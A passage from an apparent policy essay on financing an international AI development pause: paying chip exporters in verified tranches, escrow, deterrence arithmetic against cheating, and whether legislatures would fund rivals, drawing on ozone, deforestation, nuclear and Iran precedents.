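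However, the destroyed chips could no longer run existing models, and the sellers might spend the money on new hardware. A buyout therefore needs a cut-off date too, and works best alongside a cap on chip production. A buyout of Taiwan's chip factories would be much harder to arrange, because Taiwan would want to keep them for when the pause ended.

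## Releasing money only against verified compliance

Taiwan could keep its chip factories for the end of a pause but run them at full capacity before then, so a fund that paid it to hold back would need regular proof that it was doing so. Funds usually make such payments in tranches, which are instalments released only when the recipient has met a condition. Some agreements add a clawback, which lets the fund recover money after a breach. The Multilateral Fund has paid China in tranches for decades, mostly with good results.

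### How China earned each tranche

Early ozone projects paid Chinese companies one at a time. The World Bank (2014), which ran them, described this approach as slow and costly, and the approach gave nobody control over the national total. From 1997 the fund paid for whole industries instead. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to close its CFC factories. China accepted falling yearly limits on production, and independent auditors checked the plants before each new payment. China closed the last six factories on 1 July 2007, two and a half years early.

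In 2013 the fund promised a larger sum, up to $385 million, to end China's HCFC production by 2030. According to IISD (2013), China must also retire capacity it isn't using. Plants that take the money may not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty doesn't limit. The first $95 million covered four years, and in return China was to cut production by 47,000 tonnes by 2015, at about $2 per kilogram. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reports that the fund would verify China's performance before releasing more.

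A separate contract, the Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee*, covers China's use of HCFCs and sets out the whole procedure. The Fund promises $270 million under this agreement, which measures HCFCs in ODP tonnes. These weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys.

| Year | Limit on use, ODP tonnes | Tranche, $ million |
|---|---|---|
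| 2011 | None | 127.0 |
| 2012 | None | 32.9 |
| 2013 | 18,865 | 37.8 |
| 2014 | 18,865 | 32.4 |
| 2015 | 16,979 | 39.9 |

To get a tranche, China had to submit its evidence at least eight weeks before the committee met, or twelve weeks for requests above $5 million. The World Bank chose an independent body to check national use against the limit. Other inspectors visited a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines that factories had converted that year. China also needed a working system of licences and quotas, and had to have spent more than 20% of the previous tranche.

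If China missed a target, it lost its right to the next payment until it had met its obligations. The committee could also deduct $160 for every ODP kilogram above the limit, about twice what the fund was paying to remove a kilogram. Exceeding the 2014 limit by 250 tonnes, little more than 1%, could have cost China the whole final tranche. The deduction applied only to the contract's own funding, and the penalty clause did not require China to repay money it had already spent.

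The Executive Committee rules on each breach. The contract protects China as well, because the committee can't reduce the funding by changing its general policies later.

The schedule let China receive 59% of the money before any limit applied, because factories had to buy new machines first. The committee would also consider the last tranche in late 2015, before China's figures for that year were due, so if China had broken the tightest limit, the fund would have found out only after releasing all the money. China still had a reason to comply, since it wanted money for the next stage.

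An exporter under an AI pause would have fewer machines to buy, so a fund could pay it after each quarter's inspection. The fund should withhold the last payment until auditors have checked the exporter's compliance for the final year.

### The return of CFC-11

In May 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the chemicals China had given up, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than expected since 2013. Researchers later traced more than half of the increase to China, mainly the east. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency then bought samples from Chinese suppliers and found that foam makers were using CFC-11 again.

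The agency thought the fund's next project had contributed to the use of the banned chemical. China had begun to phase out the HCFC that foam makers used, just as stricter building standards raised demand for foam ingredients. HCFC prices rose, which made the banned chemical attractive. An AI pause could have a similar effect, because a cap on chip production would raise the price of every chip sold outside the cap.

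China at first called the agency's accusations baseless, but it also sent inspectors to 1,172 companies and admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". According to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the authorities closed three small illegal plants with about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 on site and fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000). They also required producers to install meters that track carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Chemical companies offered rewards to informants.

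Emissions soon fell sharply. China avoided any formal finding against it and lost no money, although Japan warned that continued production could make it hard to keep supporting the fund at the same level.

The Montreal Protocol itself gave other countries little basis for action. UNEP's *Solutions pour lutter contre la production et le commerce illicites de substances* (2022) explains that the treaty has no procedure for verifying the data countries report and doesn't define illegal production. The committee that handles breaches considers only production that a country has reported, and it can gather information on a country's territory only if that country invites it. Independent checks come through the fund's contracts with developing countries. The fund had finished paying China to close CFC factories before the emissions rose, so it had no CFC payments left to withhold.

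Even if a contract had been active, the fund couldn't have withheld the full penalty, because a fund can't withhold more than it still owes. At $160 per kilogram, China's annual penalty for 7,000 tonnes would have been $1.1 billion, four times the value of the whole HCFC agreement.

Outsiders found the breach because CFC-11 can be measured in the air, but secret AI training leaves no comparable trace that scientists on another continent could detect. Even under the ozone treaty, governments have been slow to close gaps in monitoring. IISD (2022) reports that some delegates still considered the existing system sufficient four years after the breach was discovered. In July 2026, according to IISD, the parties were still discussing pilot sites for more air monitoring.

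### Norway's payments to Brazil

Norway has tied money even more directly to results. In 2008 it promised Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 for slowing deforestation in the Amazon. Brazil's development bank set up the Amazon Fund to receive the money. The amount Brazil could raise depended on how far deforestation had fallen below its average over an earlier decade, at $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Brazil's space agency measured the cleared area by satellite, and other countries could check the images.

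Norway paid the full $1 billion. When deforestation rose in 2016, Norway cut its next payment by more than half, as the formula required. It stopped paying in 2019, withholding about $33 million, after President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that ran the fund. Roughly 3 billion reais already in the fund sat unused until a new government revived the fund in January 2023.

Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon rose after Norway stopped its payments, from about 10,100 square kilometres in the year to July 2019 to 13,000 two years later. The payments had averaged about $110 million a year, while Brazil's beef exports alone earned more than $7 billion in 2019. The ranchers who cleared land weren't receiving the payments. Deforestation fell after 2022, under a new government that enforced the law more strictly.

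Chips would be easier for a pause fund, because Taiwan's government needs to control a few companies instead of thousands of landowners. But the fund would have to withhold enough money to matter to the companies.

### When withheld money deters

Withholding money deters a breach if:

p × (W + F) > G

Here p is the chance that inspectors detect the breach, W is the money the fund would withhold, F is any further penalty and G is the gain from breaking the limit. The condition is separate from the participation constraint because a state may gain from joining but gain even more by joining and cheating.

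Suppose a chip exporter receives $10 billion a year and could earn an extra $3 billion by exceeding its production limit. Inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting the breach. If a breach costs the exporter a year's payments, its expected loss is $6 billion and it does better to comply. If it loses only one quarterly tranche of $2.5 billion, the expected loss is $1.5 billion and it profits by cheating. A breach should therefore stop several tranches, or cost the exporter a deposit it paid on joining.

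The exporter also has to believe that the money will arrive if it complies. If it expects to receive only 47% of what donors promised, as in the earlier estimate based on climate funds, a year's payments are worth $4.7 billion to it. The expected loss falls to $2.8 billion, which is less than the gain. Unreliable donors would thus weaken both deterrence and the incentive to join.

A leading AI developer could gain far more by cheating. Investors expected to value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, so suppose a secret lead over its rivals would be worth another $2 trillion to such a company. Suppose also that the fund pays it $20 billion a year and inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden training run.

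| $ billion | Chip exporter | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a breach | 3 | 2,000 |
| Chance of detection | 60% | 90% |
| Payments at stake | 10 | 20 |
| Expected loss | 6 | 18 |
| Payments needed to deter | 5 | 2,222 |

No realistic fund could put $2.2 trillion at stake. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because detection could also lead governments to stop the training before the developer gained anything. If detection always stopped the training in time, the expected gain would be $200 billion, still eleven times the expected loss. With a 99% chance of detection, the expected gain and loss would both be about $20 billion. Nearly all of that improvement comes from stopping the training rather than from withholding money.

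A government backing a leading developer might value military power at much more than $2 trillion and expect its lead to protect it from any penalty. Withholding payments can keep a chip exporter within its limit, but restraining a leading developer would require inspectors who can have the chips switched off.

### What inspectors could confirm

A tranche also needs a condition that inspectors can check with confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options for an agreement between states that might try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start physical inspections of known data centres immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none were removed. Chips that report their own location would reduce the access inspectors need, but they would first need much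 better protection against tampering.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a record of all its work, and inspectors could repeat samples of that work on computers both sides trust, then calculate whether enough unexplained computing time remained for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the data connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can serve users but can't easily be combined to train a model. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but they expected one type of secure add-on processor to take less than two years to design and test.

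| Promise | Confidence in a check | Suitable condition for payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips remain at their site | High, with inspectors present | Yes |
| Known factories stay within their production limit | Fairly high, because there are few of them | Yes |
| Declared chips are switched off | High | Yes |
| No training run at a declared site exceeds the limit | Moderate, with extensive access | Only alongside other checks |
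| No undeclared chips exist | Low to moderate | No |

The confidence levels are rough judgements. They suggest that payments suit exporters partly because an exporter promises to limit a physical product made in a few large factories, whereas a developer promises not to use its chips in a particular way.

The MIRI draft, which Scher also helped write, relies mainly on the simpler methods. Plan A's planners expect governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, but even that would leave the equivalent of 900,000 H100s out of 60 million unaccounted for.

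No inspector could certify that a country has no hidden chips, so a fund that waited for that would never pay. A fund could instead release money for what inspectors have confirmed and keep the right to stop payments if evidence of hidden chips appeared later. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to help with almost any kind of check. China's rewards for informants were meant to help in the same way.

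### Less time to respond

Inspectors also have to find a breach early enough for other governments to act. In Gan's November 2026 model, they have less time to do so as compute grows. A trailing country that secretly resumed training would take 12 months to catch up with the leader if it began at the start of a pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two.

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter a breach at the start. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this doesn't make the pause safe. If inspection effort stays the same, the chance of timely detection falls to about 24% after one year and 17% after two, because inspectors have fewer months to find a breach.

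Under the simple deterrence condition, the money at stake would have to rise as cheating became faster. If $10 billion was just enough to deter cheating at the start, the fund would need about $13 billion after one year and $19 billion after two. Tapering payments would therefore weaken deterrence. A fund could instead hold back part of each tranche and release it at the end, so that a trailing developer had more to lose each year. But a recipient that needed the money for wages and loans could not wait until then.

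More inspection might be cheaper than larger payments. Gan finds that monitoring must roughly double over two years to keep deterring a breach. Faster responses also help, since cooperation in the main example lasts only 10.9 months instead of 18.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme. A committee like the ozone fund's, which need meet only twice a year under UNEP's rules, would be far too slow to decide how to respond to a secret training run, though it could still decide on the money later.

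These figures are illustrative, and the money at stake would not need to rise so fast under a production cap. An exporter's gain from selling extra chips doesn't follow this timetable, so the exporter's payments could stay level.

### When the donors stop paying

Recipients face the opposite risk, that they comply and donors don't pay. Climate funds show how far payments can fall short of pledges, and an agreement with North Korea shows how such a shortfall can end a nuclear freeze.

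In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. International inspectors confirmed the freeze at the declared sites for eight years. Oil deliveries often came late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme elsewhere, and the donors stopped sending oil. North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors that December and restarting its reactor, so the donors could no longer monitor the part of the programme that had stayed frozen until then.

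Escrow would reduce this risk. Donors would pay in advance into an account controlled by a neutral party, which would release each tranche when inspectors confirmed compliance. Donors could not take the money back in the meantime. The ozone fund has a similar arrangement for China, in which the World Bank acts as trustee of money from the treaty's parties under its *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997). But a trustee can release only money that donors have already deposited.

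The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under the control of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money, much of it to repay Iran's loans. A tribunal with three American, three Iranian and three neutral judges took over the remaining disputes. Algeria had to confirm only one event, whereas a pause fund would need a new certificate every few months for years.

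Suppose a pause fund owes exporters $100 billion a year and keeps the next twelve months of payments in escrow. Donors would deposit $100 billion before the pause began and add $25 billion each quarter as the fund paid exporters. They would have to raise $200 billion by the end of the first year but nothing in the final year, when the escrow would cover the remaining payments. If donors stopped paying, exporters would still have a year of payments, which matches the notice period for leaving under the MIRI draft.

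Escrow also helps with disputed findings. If withheld money went back to donors, they would gain from accusing an exporter of cheating. The fund should instead keep a disputed tranche in the account until an independent panel has ruled on it, and spend any forfeited money on inspections. Even then, if inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, an honest exporter would expect to lose $500 million of its $10 billion. It would want either that much more money or a quick way to appeal before joining.

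China and the United States might not agree on where to keep the account. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, so China would have reason to distrust a bank in New York or Brussels. The United States would hardly accept one in Shanghai. Legislatures would also have to approve the first $100 billion before any factory had slowed down.

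## Whether voters and legislatures would pay a rival

An American president can sign a pause agreement, but a majority in both houses of Congress must approve the money, usually every year. If the agreement is a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate must also consent to it. If contributions followed the UN scale of assessments, the United States would owe $22 billion a year to a fund of $100 billion a year. It has previously paid governments it distrusted and contributed to a treaty fund for poorer countries, but the sums were far smaller.

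| Purpose | American money per year |
|---|---|
| Dismantling Soviet weapons, 1992–2001 | $300–475 million |
| Buying Russian bomb uranium, 1993–2013 | About $850 million, nearly all from power companies |
| Fuel oil for North Korea, 1995–2002 | About $50 million |
| Ozone fund, 1991–1993 | $13–20 million |
| Pause fund, on the UN scale | $22 billion |

### Soviet warheads and bomb uranium

In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on the collapsing Soviet Union, much of it on humanitarian aid. They withdrew the plan after an upset in a Pennsylvania Senate election convinced colleagues that voters wanted the money spent at home. Later that month Nunn and a Republican senator, Richard Lugar, asked for up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. According to Nikitin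 and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, they warned that someone might steal, sell or use the weapons as the Soviet state fell apart. The Senate approved the request by 86 votes to 8.

Congress started the Nunn-Lugar programme out of fear and kept funding it after the immediate crisis had passed. Woolf (2001), in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, reports that some members complained that the United States was subsidising Russia's military. Congress responded by refusing to pay for retired officers' housing, environmental clean-up or the conversion of arms factories to civilian work.

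Supporters could also point to results. The programme deactivated more than 7,500 warheads, according to DTRA's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, and helped Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Belarus give up all of theirs. In June 1996 the American, Russian and Ukrainian defence ministers planted sunflowers at a former missile base in Ukraine.

William Perry, the American minister at that ceremony, called the programme "defense by other means". The comparison was persuasive because both kinds of defence came from the same budget. Woolf notes that the Pentagon was spending about $8 billion a year on its long-range nuclear forces, roughly twice what Nunn-Lugar cost in its first ten years. An AI pause would not offer Congress a similar saving, because private companies pay for most of the AI race.

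Russia let the main agreement expire in 2013. By then it could afford the work itself, and it did not want American contractors at its military sites. The next year, after Russia seized Crimea, the House voted to bar most of the remaining money until Russian forces left Ukraine. A similar crisis over Taiwan could threaten a pause fund that paid China.

The uranium deal avoided most of these arguments because it was a purchase. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it as reactor fuel over 20 years. Russia earned about $17 billion. American power companies used the fuel to generate roughly a tenth of the country's electricity, and they and their customers covered nearly all the cost. Congress had to provide money once, $325 million in 1998, when a dispute over unsold uranium threatened to stop deliveries.

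Under a pause, China would have much less to sell. It could offer computing time on chips that no longer train models, but few American companies would want to send their data there. Legislators could at least see destroyed chips, which makes the chip buyout described earlier easier to defend than payments for orders that a factory never filled.

### Fuel oil for North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework, a nuclear freeze in North Korea, left the plutonium plant standing. The two reactors offered in return would cost an estimated $4.6 billion. South Korea promised to pay 70% of that and Japan about $1 billion. The United States spent about $400 million in total, mainly on fuel oil.

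President Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress, and many of them regarded the deal as appeasement. They kept the oil budget small and attached conditions to it. The international consortium that ran the project went into debt to buy oil. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, only a year before the first reactor was supposed to be finished. The consortium cancelled the reactors in 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October.

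Eight years without new North Korean plutonium cost the United States about $50 million a year, which was cheap. But North Korea still had its reactor and spent fuel, so opponents could say at every budget vote that the United States was paying for nothing. An AI pause would also be a freeze that left China's chips and engineers in place, so a fund that paid China would face the same complaint every year.

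### Iran's money

Politicians have objected even to giving a rival its own money back. The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran access to assets that foreign banks had frozen under sanctions. CNN's *Trump’s $300 billion problem on the Iran agreement* (2026) cites estimates that the assets were worth around $50 billion, but Donald Trump, then a candidate, repeatedly said they were worth $150 billion and would fund terrorism. Other Republicans argued that the money was "fungible", meaning that a dollar Iran received for food would free another dollar for weapons.

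A separate payment of $1.7 billion caused at least as much anger. It settled a claim over $400 million that the United States had frozen in 1979, plus $1.3 billion in interest. The interest came from a standing government account for legal claims, so Congress had no vote on it. That made the payment easier to deliver, though harder to defend. The first $400 million arrived in cash in January 2016, the weekend Iran released several American prisoners. Officials later admitted holding the cash back until the prisoners had left, and opponents called it a ransom.

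In June 2026, during a war with Iran, the Trump administration signed an interim deal that waived sanctions on Iranian oil and envisaged a $300 billion reconstruction fund. Vice President JD Vance said other countries would supply the money, and only if Iran changed its behaviour. The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) reports that American officials suggested Iran would spend its unfrozen assets on American goods.

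Kaczynski and Hansler (2026), in *Trump's Iran agreement embraces sanctions relief*, point out that Trump, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spent years denouncing such concessions. Some Republicans still did. Roger Wicker, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the agreement as soon as Congress received it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Congress Receives Iran Deal and Some Senate Republicans Immediately Criticize It*. Reason's *No, Trump isn't 'paying' Iran $24 billion to end the war* (2026), by contrast, accused hawks of exploiting confusion over sanctions relief to sabotage the peace.

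The deal collapsed within a month because of a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States revoked the oil waivers. Krauss (2026) writes in *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* that the source of the $300 billion was still unclear.

Resistance to paying a rival depends partly on who signs the deal. A president known for hostility to China might get a payment through Congress that a president from the other party could not. But the next president could stop the payments, so a fund would need support from both parties to last.

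### The ozone fund in 1990

In May 1990, the first Bush administration refused to support a new fund for ozone. It argued that the World Bank could pay from existing resources, and feared that the fund would set a precedent for much larger claims over climate change. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, led the opposition.

The administration reversed its position in June, two weeks before the London meeting. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, had pressed for the change, and so had American senators and chemical companies. The companies already faced limits at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too, and some expected to sell the substitutes.

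The low price made agreement easier. The US share, a quarter of the fund's first budget, was $40 million over three years, or $60 million if China and India joined. Congress had also just taxed ozone-depleting chemicals, and the tax raised hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To address worries about precedent, the parties wrote into the treaty that the fund did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

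A pause treaty would need the same sentence, since legislators would ask which technology they would have to pay for next. Industry support would be harder to get. DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, but Nvidia would have no substitute for the chips that a production cap stopped it from selling. Nvidia might still prefer a pause that also bound Chinese chip makers to one that applied only at home.

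### Opinion and policy in 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that a strict pause would have less support than a slowdown.

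Foreign aid is much less popular. When the health research group KFF polled Americans in early 2025, their average guess was that aid took up 26% of the federal budget, while the true figure was about 1%. Nearly six in ten said the country spent too much on aid, but only about a third still did after hearing the true figure. A $22 billion contribution would be about 0.3% of the budget, so its supporters could reasonably defend the cost, but they would have more trouble defending who received it.

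Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, quote his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted safety measures that would let the United States keep its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted Congress to slow AI development. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

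The same weekend, Chinese President Xi Jinping used a summit in New Delhi to propose a China-led network for sharing open-source AI with developing economies, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). The network would bring China influence without requiring it to send money to a rival or stop training its own models.

The two governments moved somewhat closer that autumn. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain under human control. The two leaders did not announce a limit on training.

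Amodei wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that included China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the global pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei put the chance of China joining at "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two.

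Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would tighten security and export controls, which would hold China back, and China would limit its own AI because the technology threatened the Communist Party's power. Neither step requires anyone to pay China. Tighter export controls could even make a fund harder to negotiate, because China would be contributing to an agreement led by the country restricting its chip supply.

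### What Beijing would be paying for

On the UN scale, China would owe $20 billion a year. The narrow fund described earlier, which pays only four exporters, would send about 38% of its money to Taiwan, including $7.6 billion of China's contribution. The broad fund, which also accepts claims from American companies and data-centre owners, would send almost $10 billion of China's contribution to American firms.

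China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and opposes agreements that treat it as a state. Paying TSMC or an industry association in Taiwan would avoid some of that difficulty, but China could still object that the money would help Taiwan arm itself. The narrow fund would provide $38 billion a year, more than the roughly $31 billion Taiwan planned to spend on defence in 2026. Even if all the money went to chip companies, Taiwan's government would collect taxes from them and would not have to rescue them itself, which would leave it more to spend on defence. Chinese officials could therefore argue, as Republicans did about Iran, that the money is fungible.

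China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but spending abroad is a sensitive subject there too. In 2018 police broke into the home of Sun Wenguang, a retired professor, during a live radio interview as he criticised China for spending money in Africa while people at home were poor. Beijing can suppress such complaints more easily than Washington can, but it would still have to explain why Chinese taxpayers were supporting Taiwan's largest company.

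American payments to China would be small. In the broad fund, Chinese data-centre owners would receive about $2 billion a year, of which the United States would pay around $440 million. This is about what Nunn-Lugar cost in its peak year, not adjusted for inflation. Neither side would gain much by keeping such a small payment in the agreement, and including it could make the whole fund lose its support in Congress.

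### Keeping money out of the rivalry

The simplest solution is for the United States and China to accept limits without paying each other. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the Soviet Union received no money for destroying more. Each side wanted the other's missiles gone, and inspectors could watch the destruction. An AI pause could work the same way if both governments feared losing control of AI, or each feared the other's progress, but it would fail if either thought it was about to win the AI race.

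The two powers could then contribute only to payments for other states. Congress has supported such payments for decades. It has given Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid since the late 1980s, largely to preserve Egypt's peace with Israel, though it has sometimes withheld part of it over human rights. Most of the money buys weapons from American companies, which therefore support the aid. In 2024 Congress also approved $7.1 billion over 20 years for three Pacific island states, which give the United States exclusive military access to their territory. Members of both parties wanted to keep China out. Supporters of a pause negotiated with China could not use that argument, but they could still describe payments to Taiwan and South Korea as help for friends.

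China's contribution need not go to Taiwan. In the narrow fund, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan would together receive about $62 billion a year, so all $20 billion from China could go to them while other donors paid Taiwan. China's money would still free up other donors' money for Taiwan, so separate accounts would change what each government had to admit more than where the money went. That could be enough for a government that mainly wanted to avoid recognising Taiwan.

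Congress would have to approve a levy on chips only once, whereas opponents of an appropriation could try to block it every year. But the companies that would pay the levy have very effective lobbyists. Vance's assurance that taxpayers would not fund Iran did not end that dispute, so calling the money private would probably not overcome objections if some of it went to China.

Trade terms can disguise a transfer better. In 2010 China agreed to cut tariffs on 539 kinds of Taiwanese goods, while Taiwan cut its own on only 267, so China favoured Taiwan without paying it directly. But China began withdrawing some of these concessions in 2024 as relations worsened. Promises to buy goods can also fail. In January 2020 China agreed to buy an additional $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown later found that it had bought none of the additional amount, partly because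 of the pandemic. A pause fund could supplement its payments with trade terms, but an exporter that closed production lines would want a payment that did not depend on its relations with Beijing.

Legislatures find it easiest to pay their own people. When China stopped buying American farm products during the 2018–2019 trade war, the Trump administration paid farmers about $23 billion, close to the annual cost of the pause fund. The administration used an existing borrowing authority, so Congress did not have to pass a new programme. In 2022 Congress voted about $53 billion for the chip industry, including money that later went to TSMC and Samsung for factories in the United States.

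If every government compensated its own companies, no money would have to cross a border. That could work for the United States and China, but Taiwan's losses under a production cap could equal a third to three-quarters of its central government's budget of roughly $100 billion a year. Exporters like Taiwan would still need help from abroad.

### Whether payment rewards extortion

A state that gets paid to stop doing something dangerous may start again, and others may copy it. North Korea froze its plutonium plant in 1994 in return for fuel oil. In 2007, after its first nuclear test, other governments promised it another million tonnes, or aid of equal value, to disable the same plant. North Korea blew up the plant's cooling tower in front of television cameras, and the United States contributed about $2.5 million to the cost. Less than a year later, North Korea tested a second bomb. Destroying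 equipment in public can therefore win support for a payment without removing much of the danger.

Taiwan built its factories to sell chips and would keep running them if nobody had ever suggested a fund, so paying it to stop is more like buying a farm to build a reservoir than paying a blackmailer. The comparison to blackmail does fit a state that starts a frontier AI programme only to collect payment, but a cut-off date would usually exclude such a programme. A state whose programme was already dangerous could still demand more money to stop.

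A frightened payer might accept that. On the earlier estimate of what Americans will pay for safety, $22 billion a year is worth spending if the pause cuts each person's yearly risk of death by one in 200,000. If extortion tripled the bill to $66 billion, the pause would have to cut that risk by about one in 67,000. A government that took AI risk seriously would still consider this a small reduction to ask for, and would much rather pay the larger bill than lose a race to uncontrolled AI.

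The argument works only if the money buys a pause. It also gives the recipient a reason to ask for more, since a payer that believes its survival is at stake has no obvious limit on what it will pay. Donors could protect themselves by publishing a fixed payment formula before negotiations began and refusing to pay in response to threats, but this would be hard to stick to if the threat came from a leading developer. Mutual restraint between the United States and China avoids the problem because neither can get money by becoming more dangerous.
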